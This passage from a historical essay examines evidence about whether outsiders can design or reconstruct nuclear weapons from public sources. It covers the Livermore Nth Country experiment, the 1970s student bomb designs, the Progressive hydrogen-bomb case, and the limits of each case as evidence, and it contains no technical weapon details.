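The critique and Frank's statement are compatible if Livermore concluded that the device would explode with militarily useful force but rejected the designers' estimate of its yield. Frank might have considered a device that fell well short of that estimate a success, while Eby and Germain might have considered it a case of overconfidence. This seems the most likely reading of the documents. Wellerstein's guess of a few kilotons is close to the lower end of what "the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima" can mean, so he and Frank may have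 differed mainly over how much credit such an explosion deserved.

### What the cuts hide

The predicted yield, the yield that Livermore calculated and the test results that the laboratory gave the designers are all still secret. This secrecy doesn't show whether Livermore thought the design was good, because the reviewers would have wanted to hide either verdict. A favorable one would tell a reader that this kind of design works, and a list of faults would help the next designer avoid them.

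The designers' full report of December 1966, which contains their physics, has never been released. Durso (2019) requested it from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that runs the weapons laboratories. Officials found the report but told him that it needed a declassification review that would take "quite a long time", and asked whether the public summary would do. He asked them to go ahead with the review. In his last published message to them, he asks whether it is still in progress. The National Security Archive has appealed against the cuts to the 1969 report, arguing that the department may have withheld information it had already released from the 1967 report.

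The 1966 report would show how the designers reasoned but not whether they were right, because they finished it before the laboratory's evaluation appeared. Frank's two conclusions and the end of Eby and Germain's summary, only a few sentences in all, would do more to answer that question.

### An experiment with no way to fail

If the design would have worked, how much that proves depends on the question. In his memorandum, Hudgins asked whether a few well-trained people *can* design a credible weapon with modest effort and no secret information, and one clear success is enough to answer yes. Popular accounts usually answer a broader question. Nautilus, for example, presents the experiment as proof that a library, some electronics and a supply of machined metal are all that a country needs to design a bomb. Supporting that claim would require knowing how often such attempts succeed and which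 of the team's advantages were decisive, and the experiment was not set up to test either.

Nobody decided beforehand what would count as failure. Frank wrote that the experiment was to last one year, because Dobson and Pipkorn had one-year appointments, but they needed about nineteen months to reach their first complete design. If the laboratory had kept to its original schedule, it would have had to report that two physicists working half-time could not design a weapon in the time allowed. Instead, it renewed their appointments, added a third physicist and let the designers decide when they were finished. This was a reasonable way to learn what they could eventually do, but it meant that the experiment could fail only if the designers gave up or the laboratory rejected their final design, and nobody had set criteria for rejecting it.

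The lack of a comparison group matters more for anyone who wants to know how much weapons capability follows from general physics. The designers had a physicist's education, a large open literature that included some writing about weapons, and a laboratory that would run calculations and experiments on request. If they succeeded, they did so with all three together. Livermore would have needed a second team with the same education but only ordinary physics books to see what the open literature contributed. It could also have tested how much secrecy hindered the designers by giving the same task to three equally new physicists with access to the classified library. Such teams would have been expensive, and Livermore had little reason to pay for them, since it wanted to know what an Nth country could do with everything available to it.

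The assessors all came from the laboratory that had run the experiment. Eby, Germain and Frank worked there, and the released documents do not mention an evaluation by Los Alamos or anyone else outside Livermore. It isn't clear which way this would have biased the result. People who had spent three years on an experiment might have wanted it to succeed, and a laboratory worried about the spread of nuclear weapons might have welcomed an alarming answer. But professional designers might also have been inclined to find fault with newcomers, and the critique is not flattering. The assessors also knew whose design they were reading. They could have reduced any bias by mixing it with designs from Livermore's early years and asking someone to judge them all without knowing who had produced each one.

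Livermore also judged the design by calculation. Its programs were much better than the designers', and its staff had seen real tests, but the laboratory was still predicting how an untested device would behave. The experiment's "success" therefore rested on Livermore's calculation that the designers' predictions were good enough.

Frank estimated that the three men were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates, which limits the result in another way. If three people were chosen at random from all American physicists with doctorates, the chance that all of them would be in the top quarter is ¼ × ¼ × ¼, or 1 in 64. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about what three ordinary physicists could do. It is better evidence about a government, which would not choose at random either. A state that wanted a weapon would look for its ablest people, and it could assign more than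 three, employ them full time and let them talk to one another. But its support staff might not be as good as Livermore's, and its best physicists might be less well trained than these three.

### One success in one trial

Let *p* be the share of comparable teams, working under the same conditions, that would produce a credible design. Livermore observed one team and, on the favourable reading, one success. A 95% confidence interval is the usual way to express how uncertain *p* is with only one team. It is a range built by a method that captures the true value at least 95% of the time.

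For a single success, the calculation is simple. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing one success in one trial is also *p*. The standard exact method sets the lower end of the interval at the rate where a result this good would happen only 2.5% of the time, which gives

*p* = 0.025.

So the range runs from 2.5% to 100%. The upper end is 100% because, with no failures, we cannot rule out that a team would always succeed. One success in one trial is therefore consistent with a task that 39 teams in 40 would fail, and with one that no team would fail.

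More teams would have narrowed the range slowly. If *n* teams all succeed, the lower end of the range is the *n*th root of 0.025, which is about 16% for two teams and 29% for three. Livermore would have needed six teams, all successful, to raise the lower end above 50%.

The interval may seem too pessimistic to a reader who thinks a first attempt is unlikely to succeed at a nearly impossible task. Bayesian statistics, which revises a starting opinion as evidence comes in, partly supports that intuition. Suppose a reader starts by treating every value of *p* from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which gives an average estimate of 50%. One success raises that average to 67%, and one failure would lower it to 33%. But after one success, the reader's opinion is still spread over most of the range, with a 95% interval from about 16% to 99%.

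Both calculations assume that the trial was a success. Let *q* be the probability, in the reader's view, that the Livermore design would have worked. The average estimate then becomes

(1 + *q*) / 3.

A reader who is certain that the design would have worked estimates that such teams succeed 67% of the time, and one who puts *q* at 80% estimates 60%. A reader who shares Wellerstein's doubts and puts *q* at 50% stays at the starting estimate of 50% and learns nothing from the experiment about that rate. The absence of a verdict from the laboratory therefore matters as much as the small number of teams.

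The same is true of the narrower question that Hudgins asked. One success refutes the claim that nobody can design a weapon without secret information, but only if it really was a success. Failure would have shown much less, because others might have succeeded where these three failed.

### Credible for whom

The designers claimed that their design was credible, meaning that experts would expect it to work. Eby and Germain's objections mostly concern whether it was reliable, meaning that its owner could count on it to explode with roughly the expected force whenever it was used. The designers produced detailed drawings, and journalists later reported that a machine shop could have made the device from them. But the experiment's rules let the designers assume that any material could take any shape, so nobody checked whether a real workshop could make the device.

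A real programme would also have treated a test as a step in development, whereas the designers assumed it would end the experiment. If the explosion was smaller than predicted, a weapons laboratory would use the measurements to correct its calculations and improve the next version. The error that Eby and Germain suspected is therefore serious in a design submitted once on paper, but much less serious for a state willing to test.

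A state that did not test would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. The designers thought a real Nth country might build only five copies of their design. Five weapons of doubtful yield could still frighten a neighbour, which could hardly plan on all of them failing. But the government that owned them might have to rely on them in a war. American intelligence analysts had this risk in mind in 1961 when they doubted that a state would stockpile an untested weapon of its own design.

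Terrorists would need a much smaller yield than a military would. Wellerstein takes "militarily significant" to have meant a dozen kilotons or so, and contrasts this with Theodore Taylor's argument that an explosion of less than a kiloton could kill a great many people in the wrong place. Taylor was a former Los Alamos weapons designer who began warning about nuclear terrorism in the 1970s. Eby and Germain's doubts about the yield would hardly matter to a group that wanted to kill many people.

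The Livermore experiment is not a good model of a terrorist group. The designers chose the harder of two approaches, partly because it suited a country planning a lasting weapons programme, and they had years to work and a laboratory to answer their requests. Terrorists would have no reason to make the same choice and could not expect the same help. Wellerstein concluded that the experiment was probably useless as evidence about terrorism. Selden disagreed. He told an interviewer in 2003 that a terrorist group could certainly develop a weapon "if they're really technically savvy and have a lot of resources".

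His two conditions are demanding. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History cites a 2006 estimate by the arms control specialists Peter Zimmerman and Jeffrey Lewis that a terrorist bomb project would cost about $5.4 million. It also cites the political scientist John Mueller, a sceptic about nuclear terrorism, who reported that al-Qaeda had set aside $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction, most of it for chemical weapons.

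## Student bomb designs of the 1970s

Taylor's point about small explosions was part of a larger warning, and in the 1970s several students tried to show that he was right. In 1974 John McPhee published *The Curve of Binding Energy*, a portrait of Taylor. Taylor and Mason Willrich published *Nuclear Theft: Risks and Safeguards* soon afterwards. Taylor argued that getting fissile material was the only real barrier to a terrorist group building a crude nuclear weapon, because the government had long since declassified any secrets that had once protected the design. He wanted the United States and other countries to guard the material much more strictly.

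The Atomic Energy Commission was then planning a "plutonium economy", in which power stations would run on plutonium as well as uranium. Reactors make plutonium as they run, but it stays in the used fuel until a chemical plant separates it out, a step called reprocessing. Used fuel is too radioactive for thieves to handle easily. According to an expert report excerpted in *Findings on Plutonium*, a page from the Canadian campaign group CCNR, a highly organised terrorist group might be able to make a crude weapon from stolen material, but the fuel cycle of the time contained none it could use. The threat would appear only if the industry began to reprocess and recycle plutonium, or brought in reactors that needed highly enriched uranium.

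Taylor was claiming that thieves could get the material, that a small group could find or work out a design, that the group could build the bomb without killing themselves, and that the explosion would be large enough to matter. A student working on paper could test only the claim about the design, which also took far fewer resources to test than the others.

### The NOVA film

NOVA, an American public television series about science, had been running for less than a year when it commissioned the first of the student bomb designs, from a student working with unclassified information. The archive record of the resulting film, GBH's *The Plutonium Connection* (1975), gives a recording date of 15 February 1975, and TheTVDB's entry on the film (2009) puts the first broadcast on 9 March.

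GBH's archive description opens by saying that it is "easy to build an atom bomb from non-classified materials". It then takes up Taylor's question about stolen plutonium, crediting him with McPhee's book, and ends by promising to investigate how easy it would be to *design* a bomb. The description conflates building a bomb with designing one, as later newspaper stories often did. It does not name the student or anyone who assessed the design, or say how long the work took.

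The producers wanted to demonstrate an answer they already had from a former weapons designer. If their student had given up after a month, they could have filmed that too, but it would have made a much duller program. Livermore's managers, by contrast, wanted to know the answer for their own purposes.

### John Aristotle Phillips at Princeton

Phillips became the best known of the students. He transferred from Berkeley to Princeton in 1975 and studied physics and engineering. According to Lange's column *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, in Princeton's alumni magazine, he made the journey by motorcycle and became the tiger mascot at football games because nobody else volunteered. Lange writes that Phillips had no idea what his average mark was, but knew he needed a good one in a seminar on disarmament and arms control. Harold Feiveson, a Princeton arms control specialist, taught the seminar with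 Freeman Dyson, a physicist at the nearby Institute for Advanced Study.

Phillips read McPhee's book in the seminar and decided to prove Taylor's claim. He later explained that if an "average — or below-average in my case" physics student could design a workable bomb on paper, the federal government would see that plutonium needed stronger safeguards. In May 1976 he handed in a paper called *The Fundamentals of Atomic Bomb Design*. He had been at Princeton for less than a year, so the work cannot have taken longer, and Dyson remembered it as quick.

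Accounts differ on what the paper was for. Lange describes it as a term paper for the arms control seminar. *National Insecurity*, an article by Richard Strasser in Harvard's student newspaper, says Phillips designed the bomb as part of his junior project, the independent research that Princeton students do in their third year. The difference affects how to interpret the grade, because a physics project earns its grade mainly for the physics, while an arms control paper could earn one for showing how exposed the information was, whether or not the bomb would explode.

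Dyson agreed to advise Phillips but said he would give him no classified information. Phillips used the library and published government documents. He also made telephone calls under false pretences, so he did not work from the open literature alone. According to Lange, Phillips filled in one part of the device with a shrewd guess.

Frank Chilton, a nuclear scientist, gave the most favourable verdict, calling the design "pretty much guaranteed to work". IFLScience's *The FBI Once Confiscated A Student's Paper For Designing A Nuclear Bomb* repeats his verdict, as many retellings do. Dyson was much more doubtful. He wrote in his memoir, *Disturbing the Universe*, that Phillips had mastered the relevant physics quickly and competently, but that the bomb design was "far too sketchy" for anyone to ask meaningfully whether it would explode. He was alarmed by the part of the paper in which Phillips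 described how he had collected his information. Dyson wrote that it "gave me the shivers" that a twenty-year-old could do this so fast and with so little effort.

Chilton and Dyson may have been answering different questions. An expert who hears that a student has chosen a sound general approach can reasonably expect such a device to explode once competent people have worked out the details. Dyson was asking whether the paper contained those details. He is the better witness on that point, because he had supervised the work and had no reason to understate what was in a paper he had given an A. Lange recalls that people at Princeton argued for months about whether the bomb would work. If Dyson was right, the question had no answer, because Phillips had not specified the design fully enough.

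Wellerstein notes that some critics had a more general objection to the designs of both Phillips and Dimitri Rotow, a Harvard student, which was that neither had been tested in an explosion. He doubts the Livermore design for the same reason. This objection is less damaging to Phillips than it would be to a government, because he was imagining a terrorist group, which could accept an uncertain yield as long as there was some explosion. Dyson's doubt is more serious because it applies even to that aim.

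### The legend and the record

According to a brief later account in Time, the federal government had to classify the paper, Pakistani agents tried to kidnap Phillips, and he got an A. IFLScience wrote in its headline that the FBI confiscated the paper.

Phillips did receive an A for the paper. Dyson took it out of circulation after grading it, and neither the FBI nor any other part of the government seized it. The FBI probably got into the story because Phillips went to the bureau the following year for a different reason.

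The claim that Phillips's paper was classified has some legal basis. Under the "born classified" rule, which the House Committee on Government Operations reviewed in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a real weapon design would have been Restricted Data as soon as Phillips typed it, without any government action. Time's writer adds that the sources were all public and that the paper became top secret once Phillips had put them together. That is a fair description of the legal theory, but not of what happened at Princeton. The same law allowed the government to seek a court order against someone who disclosed such data with reason to believe that it would be used to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage, which would have been an odd charge to bring against a student for giving an essay to his professor.

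Early in 1977 someone from the Pakistani embassy did contact Phillips about his design. Strasser writes that Pakistani diplomatic officials asked for a copy, and that Phillips told the CIA, the FBI and Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin. When pressed, a Pakistani aide said there was nothing "sinister or underhand" in the request. In other accounts, the caller offered to buy the design. Lange adds that the French also asked for a copy, and that Phillips politely refused both. Neither Strasser nor Lange mentions a kidnapping. Nobody at the embassy had read the paper, so although the request shows that Pakistan was looking for help, it is not evidence of whether the design was any good.

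Lange also writes that Dyson and Phillips took the story to the press together, reasoning that a paper showing there were no secrets could make its point only if people heard about it. In another account, a classmate mentioned the paper to a reporter from the *Trenton Times*, and Phillips then asked Taylor, who was working at Princeton, what to do. Taylor wanted to stop a planned French nuclear sale to Pakistan and thought publicity might help. He therefore helped publicize a paper that was supposed to test his own thesis, so the publicity is not independent support for that thesis.

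Newspapers across the country picked up the story, but most missed Phillips's point, which was that there were no secrets left to find. Many reporters wrote that a student had got hold of the secrets, and some implied that he had built a bomb. Phillips appeared on a television game show, co-wrote a book about the affair, and sold the film rights to CBS, which never made the film. He ran for Congress as an anti-nuclear candidate in 1980 and 1982 and lost both times.

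### Dimitri Rotow at Harvard

Rotow worked on his designs at Harvard in about 1978, when the Phillips story was already well known. In April 1979 student editors of The Harvard Crimson wrote in an unsigned editorial, *ABC's of Bombs*, that three undergraduates had independently designed workable atomic bombs without access to classified information. They described one as a Harvard student "who managed only a B- in Physics 55", who was almost certainly Rotow. The other two were presumably Phillips and NOVA's student.

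The editors did not report how long any of the three students had worked, what help they had received or who had found the designs workable. The editors were defending a magazine that the government was trying to censor, and their argument depended on the designs being workable. They also wrote that the government had responded by classifying the designs. Phillips's design may have been classified automatically under the law, but no official came to take his paper away.

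The B- is mentioned to make the feat look easy, and Phillips used his own marks the same way. "If I could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could," he wrote. But a middling grade in one course at a selective university does not make someone average, and a student can do poorly in exams and very well on a project he chose himself. Phillips's father was a professor of engineering at Yale, and a leading physicist supervised his project. Phillips showed that he could collect the material and write the paper, but his claim about "almost any intelligent person" is a guess. The Livermore experiment does not support it either, because its physicists were carefully selected.

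### Who tried, and who got into the newspapers

Nobody knows how many students of the 1970s read McPhee's book, started to design a bomb and gave up. Reporters would not have covered these attempts, so it is very hard to estimate a success rate from the published cases.

Suppose that a share *p* of the students who try end up with a design that somebody with credentials will call workable. Suppose also that a failed attempt is only *r* times as likely as a successful one to reach the newspapers, where *r* is a small fraction. Among the attempts that readers hear about, the share of successes is then

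*p* / (*p* + *r*(1 − *p*)).

If one student in ten succeeds and a failure is one-fiftieth as likely as a success to be reported, about 85% of published cases would be successes. Three published cases would all be successes about 61% of the time, even though nine students in ten had failed. If newspapers never report a failure, *r* is zero and every published case is a success whatever the value of *p*, so the published cases carry no information about *p*.

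The figures are invented, but the selection effect is real, and it distinguishes the student designs from the Livermore experiment. Livermore named its physicists in advance and officials were waiting for the result, so a failure would at least have left a report. A single trial announced beforehand can be better evidence of how often people succeed than three that became known because they succeeded.

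The people best able to judge a student's design were working weapons designers, who could hardly say in public that it would work, or explain what was wrong with it, without giving away Restricted Data. The House Committee on Government Operations refers to a "no comment" policy that the government normally followed when people published articles about weapons. Most public verdicts on amateur designs therefore came from experts who had not seen the classified data or could not give their reasons. Popular accounts repeat Chilton's remark without his reasoning, and Livermore's verdict on its own physicists has also reached the public with little or none of the reasoning behind it.

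A different difficulty is that an adviser who knows the answer can help a student simply by letting a good idea pass and looking doubtful about a bad one. Livermore had insisted on written requests for this reason. Dyson had promised Phillips not to pass on secrets, and there is no reason to think that he broke his word, but he evidently knew more about the subject than he could say. Nobody at Princeton kept a log of possible leaks, as the Livermore physicists had.

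All the students also had more reason than the Livermore physicists to believe they could succeed. The Livermore team knew that a bomb was possible but could not be sure that people like them could design one. By 1975 a former weapons designer had said in a popular book that people with far fewer resources could do it. Such encouragement contains no technical information, but it gives someone who is stuck a reason to keep working.

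### How far the students got

The Princeton undergraduate probably achieved less in a few months than three Livermore physicists with doctorates did in about three person-years. Dyson described the paper's principles as sound but its bomb as too sketchy to assess. That fits the earliest of the three stages the Livermore team described, long before its members could calculate how the whole device would behave.

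This comparison is rough, because Livermore's designers chose a hard problem and spent months on documentation, but it helps explain how the same paper could frighten Dyson and leave him unable to say whether the bomb would work. The research frightened him, and the Phillips case is good evidence of how much research an outsider could do. One student with no clearance gathered a great deal of relevant material within an academic year, and Dyson, his adviser, who was in a position to know, thought it was too much.

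The case cannot show how much Phillips worked out for himself, because he had both good physics and documents about weapons. A design assembled mostly from documents shows that the documents are available, but not that a student could derive it from textbook physics. Dyson praised both Phillips's physics and his use of documents, but only the latter frightened him. The student papers are therefore weaker evidence than the Livermore experiment of what can be derived from general science alone, since the laboratory at least asked its designers to identify their sources.

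### The argument over guarding plutonium

Within months, Proxmire and Senator Charles Percy had both spoken about the Pakistani request on the Senate floor. According to Strasser, Proxmire said the request showed how desperate some nations were for nuclear weapons and how much the United States needed an effective policy against their spread. He also used it to embarrass the French government over its planned sale to Pakistan, as Taylor had hoped somebody would.

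The wider campaign against the plutonium economy succeeded. In April 1977 President Jimmy Carter put off commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely, and the physicist Frank von Hippel (2019), in *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control*, recalls the campaign as a fight that he and his colleagues won. The students deserve little of the credit, because India's nuclear explosion of 1974 had already alarmed Washington, and the physicists and economists who opposed the plan had arguments that did not depend on student designs. But the students made the danger of stolen plutonium vivid to people who would never read *Nuclear Theft*, since the theft sounds far more dangerous to somebody who believes that an undergraduate could design a bomb around the material.

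The case for guarding plutonium did not depend on that belief being quite true, however. Even if only one terrorist group in ten could turn stolen material into a working weapon, a government would want to keep the material from all ten, because it could not tell beforehand which one would succeed, and a single success might kill tens of thousands of people. The difference between Chilton's "guaranteed" and Dyson's "sketchy" therefore matters little for policy on plutonium. It matters more for secrecy, where the question is whether withholding information still stops anybody.

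The same student designs were used to support opposite conclusions. The Crimson's editors argued that since nobody could control the knowledge, the government should control the material and stop spreading nuclear technology under the name of the "peaceful atom". Their premise does not quite follow from the designs, because secrecy might still slow a group that has the material but little time, even if a clever student can get part of the way from open sources. The Department of Energy, which by then had taken over the Atomic Energy Commission's weapons work, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the danger of terrorism. In a June 1980 letter printed by the House committee, it defended the "born classified" rule as no less vital in an era of proliferation and terrorism than in the years after the Second World War.

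## Reconstruction from public traces: the Progressive case and later outsiders

Nine months before it wrote that letter, the Department of Energy had given up its best-known attempt to enforce the "born classified" rule in court, a lawsuit against *The Progressive*, the magazine that the Crimson's editors were defending. *The Progressive* was a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000. In early 1979 it was about to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had never held a clearance, and he told the court that if his information was not already public, it should be. The case does not necessarily show that an outsider can work out the most closely guarded ideas in weapons physics from library sources alone.

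Whether the case supports that conclusion depends on how Morland did it. Outsiders can recover a secret by derivation, working out from general science what must be true. They can also recover it by assembly, collecting what people who know the secret have let out in articles, interviews, photographs and slips of the tongue, and looking for the account that fits all of it. Derivation takes more scientific ability but no contact with anyone who knows the answer, whereas assembly works only if somebody has already solved the problem and left traces. A success by assembly therefore does not show what a physicist or a language model could rebuild from retained knowledge alone, which would take derivation.

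Most real cases combine derivation with public traces. Robert Warren, the federal judge who heard the case against *The Progressive*, mentioned the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the energy of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. The physics was Taylor's own, but he needed the photograph, which officials had chosen to release. He was also not much of an outsider, since he had studied blast waves for the British government during the war and had watched the explosion himself. The Livermore physicists kept a log of possible leaks because they knew that a few hints could influence their work without their noticing, so that it would no longer be purely derivation.

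### Howard Morland's six months

Morland had a degree in economics and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. In *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data* (2021), Wilson (2021) writes that Morland had little physics training and worked by interviewing weapons scientists and reading general reference works. He spent about six months on the project. He visited weapons plants with the Department of Energy's permission, and usually told the people he met who he was and what he was writing about. He persuaded Congressman Ronald Dellums to send the department a list of questions about plutonium production, and the department classified the questions.

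Morland and his editors, Samuel Day and Erwin Knoll, had a political purpose. They thought secrecy kept the public from arguing sensibly about nuclear weapons, and they wanted to show that the supposed secrets were not really secret. Explaining the best-known one would make that point better than any editorial. Like Phillips at Princeton, they therefore had a reason to present the work as easier than it was.

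Day sent drafts to several readers. One of them, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave his copy to George Rathjens, a professor of political science there. Rathjens telephoned the magazine and urged the editors not to publish. When they refused, he sent the draft to the Department of Energy.

For many years Rathjens had challenged his graduate students to produce a workable design for a hydrogen bomb, and none had succeeded. This is one of the few records of outsiders failing, so it is more useful than another newspaper story about a success. But the evidence is thin, because nobody recorded how many students tried or how hard, and a workable design is much harder to produce than the description Morland wrote. The students' failure weakly suggests that talking to people who knew the answer helped Morland more than a good university helped the students.

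### The compilation argument

Day sent the finished article to the department on 27 February 1979, with a letter asking officials to verify its technical accuracy. According to *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), two senior officials decided that a significant portion of the text was Restricted Data. On 2 March one of them visited the magazine and offered to help rewrite that portion so that the rest could appear. The magazine's lawyer answered that it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued on 8 March, and Judge Warren issued a temporary order against publication the next day.

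The defendants argued that Morland had only gathered facts that any diligent person could find and that other countries had or could get. The government replied that the article contained a core of information that nobody had ever published. It also claimed that even public information can become secret when someone compiles it, if the result is dangerous enough. This second claim, the compilation argument, would apply even if Morland had found every sentence of his article in print.

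A weapons secret can remain secret as a whole even when all its parts are public, because the parts are mixed with mistakes, guesses and old ideas that designers dropped. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that an explanation has to settle four questions and that the public literature offers three plausible answers to each. There are then 3 × 3 × 3 × 3, or 81, possible explanations, of which one is right. A text that gives the four correct answers together adds information, even though each answer is already in print. Warren found something of this kind. He wrote that public information suggested several possible designs for a hydrogen bomb, and that no public source correctly described the type the United States used.

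A good objection to the argument is that a foreign government could pay a team to do what one journalist did in half a year, so stopping the journalist protects little. Warren answered that the article would save such a government time. He doubted that it was a "do-it yourself" guide, since a country would still need a large and sophisticated industry and good scientists, but he thought it could be "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He also wrote that somebody had to ask the right questions or make the right guesses to produce the article. The Livermore designers had told officials much the same about their own work.

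### Scientists on both sides

The scientists argued in sworn statements, some of them secret. Hans Bethe, whose article the government had censored in 1950, supported the government. He wrote that the ideas in Morland's manuscript did not appear in the public literature, and that he did not believe scientists outside the government's weapons programmes knew them. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the government's Argonne National Laboratory, swore in support of the magazine that any competent physicist could derive the content of Morland's article from a single published work.

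Postol's claim was about derivation, or something close to it, and nobody tested it. A physicist who has already read the answer cannot easily judge how visible it was beforehand, because hints look obvious once one knows what they point to. Bethe had a similar difficulty, since he had known the answer for nearly thirty years and could only guess what outsiders had worked out. The court could have given the published work to a few physicists who knew nothing about the case and asked what they concluded from it, but heavy newspaper coverage would have made such people hard to find by then.

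The magazine later gained a witness, the Livermore weapons designer Ray Kidder, who disputed the government's technical claims. But Warren held no hearing at which lawyers could cross-examine the experts. He also rejected a suggestion that he appoint an advisory panel, saying it would only add more opinions. Morland and the editors refused clearances because accepting them would have limited what they could later write. Their lawyers accepted them, and so could not tell their clients what the secret statements contained.

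Warren found that the article did more than compile public information. He wrote that it contained concepts vital to the bomb that he did not find in public sources. If he was right, Morland either worked them out himself or got them from the people he interviewed. Morland was an economics graduate, so working them out himself would be remarkable evidence that outsiders can derive missing concepts. The interviews are the likelier source, and several accounts allow that someone may have revealed a classified idea, by accident or on purpose.

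Another of Warren's arguments was weak. He noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb, some twenty-six years after the first American one, and took this as a sign that the information was hard to get. But the number of countries with a weapon shows little about how well the idea behind it has been kept secret. Most governments had never tried to build a hydrogen bomb, and Warren had just explained that any that did would need an industrial base few possessed.

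### The injunction and how it ended

American courts are very reluctant to forbid publication in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case on several grounds, the most important being that the Atomic Energy Act specifically forbade disclosing Restricted Data. He thought people could later repair the damage to press freedom from a wrong decision against the magazine, but not the harm from a wrong decision against the government, which "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

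On 26 March he offered the two sides mediation, which the Federation of American Scientists had suggested, and gave them until two o'clock that afternoon to accept. No mediation took place, and he issued a preliminary injunction to block publication until the court decided the case. He said it was the first such injunction against a publication in American history. The article was 3,350 words long, according to Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*.

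The order held for about six months. During that time, Dimitri Rotow, the former Harvard bomb designer, was doing research for the American Civil Liberties Union. On the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, he found weapons reports that officials had declassified by mistake. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, and in June he refused, reasoning that a clerical error did not make the reports public. According to Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry *United States v. Progressive, Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, the government classified his ruling and did not let the defendants read it.

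Meanwhile, physicists at Argonne had written to Senator John Glenn, who chaired a subcommittee on nuclear proliferation. They listed published sources and complained that the government was revealing information through the way it fought the case. The Department of Energy classified the letter. *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley, printed it anyway. By MTSU's count, seven newspapers published it in all.

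One copy reached Charles Hansen, a Californian computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. In August he wrote to Senator Charles Percy describing what he had worked out from public sources, including a design of his own. The department declared the letter classified and obtained an order against *The Daily Californian*, but another newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed it on 16 September. The government then dropped its cases, saying there was nothing left to protect. On 1 October the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the case in a one-word decision, *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). Morland's article appeared in the November issue, and a year later the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

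Because the case ended this way, no higher court ruled on compilation or on the "born classified" rule. Hansen's letter is weaker support for the magazine than it looks, because he did not reach the answer independently. He had not seen Morland's article, but he had followed months of news about it and had the Argonne letter.

### Why the case is poor evidence about physics

The government had narrowed Morland's search long before he began by announcing that hydrogen bombs existed and letting some of the physicists who built them write about the subject in general terms. The department also gave him tours. World History Encyclopedia's *Restricted Data*, another review of Wellerstein's book, notes that even the existence of the American hydrogen bomb project became public because Senator Edwin Johnson blurted it out on television. Someone working only from physics would have had none of this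 help and could not have been sure that a workable design existed.

Morland also described only a single idea and how it worked in outline, which is a different task from designing a weapon. After three person-years on the simpler kind of weapon, the three Livermore physicists had seen no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing. Morland knew little physics but had a great deal of access to insiders, while the Livermore team had strong physics and almost no such access, although his article and their experiment are sometimes cited together as proof of the same thing.

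The government then confirmed that Morland was right. Until February 1979 he had a theory that fitted his fragments. By the end of March, two senior officials had judged his text secret, cabinet secretaries had sworn that it would help other countries, and a federal judge had published a finding that it was more accurate and detailed than anything in print. The Argonne physicists objected to this confirmation. They thought that nobody could have deduced from unclassified sources that Morland's account was substantially correct, and that the government had supplied the missing fact itself.

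The court seems to have understood the danger, at least for the magazine. In a June 1979 recording archived by Minnesota Public Radio (MPR, 1979), Knoll said the injunction also stopped him from confirming or denying other published material. He also said the *Milwaukee Sentinel* had sent a reporter into public libraries a few weeks earlier. That reporter already knew from the government's lawsuit that there was something worth finding.

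### What an official reaction gives away

An outsider's guess and an official's reaction to it can be put in a simple formula. Let *a* be the chance that officials object to a guess if it is right, and *b* the chance that they object if it is wrong. Once they have objected, the odds that the guess is right become

odds before × (*a* / *b*).

Suppose an outsider gives a theory a one in five chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 4. If officials object to nine in ten right guesses and only one in ten wrong guesses, the odds after an objection are 9 to 4, or about 69%. If they object to right and wrong guesses equally often (*a* = *b*), the outsider learns nothing. The outsider also learns nothing if officials never react, which is the reasoning behind the "no comment" policy that the House Committee on Government Operations described.

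A lawsuit is about the worst possible reaction by this measure. It is expensive and embarrassing, so a government will hardly ever bring one over a wrong theory, and *b* is close to zero. Hansen used the same logic when he ran a contest to design a hydrogen bomb. The winner would be the first person whose entry the Department of Energy classified.

Detailed reactions reveal more than general ones. In the invented example with 81 possible explanations, an outsider told only whether a complete explanation was right might need 80 attempts. One told which of the four parts were right would need at most eight, two for each part. The department's offer to help rewrite particular passages was therefore riskier than it may have seemed, because anyone with both Day's draft and the cleaned version would have known where the sensitive parts were. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission had reduced the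 same risk by having *Scientific American* destroy the copies it had printed.

Silence can also be informative if people expected to hear something. During the war, a Soviet expert noticed a gap in American physics journals and could draw a conclusion from it without a leak. But inferences from silence are much less reliable than inferences from lawsuits. An outsider can learn little about the Livermore design from the cuts in the reports, because reviewers had reason to remove both praise and criticism, which makes *a* and *b* nearly equal.

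### John Coster-Mullen and the bombs of 1945

John Coster-Mullen, who had no interest in designing a weapon, is the purest example of piecing together public information. He was a Wisconsin truck driver and former commercial photographer who never finished college. In 1993 he decided to make and sell models of the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki for the fiftieth anniversary, because he had noticed small errors in the models on the market. According to Michigan Public's *North Korea Designed A Nuke. So Did This Truck Driver* (2017), he drove 1,300 miles to see the full-size replicas in the museum at Los Alamos and began a brochure to go with his models. He never sold a model, but the brochure grew into a 431-page book, which he published himself and kept revising.

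Physicists had long known how such weapons work in general, so Coster-Mullen set out to learn how these two particular bombs had been put together. In a 2008 *New Yorker* profile, quoted in Overdrive's *High-culture sailing… I mean, trucking*, David Samuels asked why it should matter precisely how the first atomic weapon worked, since a working one "can be constructed in myriad ways". The details matter to historians but hardly to weapons designers. Coster-Mullen could not have found them by calculation, which cannot show which of many workable choices the engineers of 1945 happened to make.

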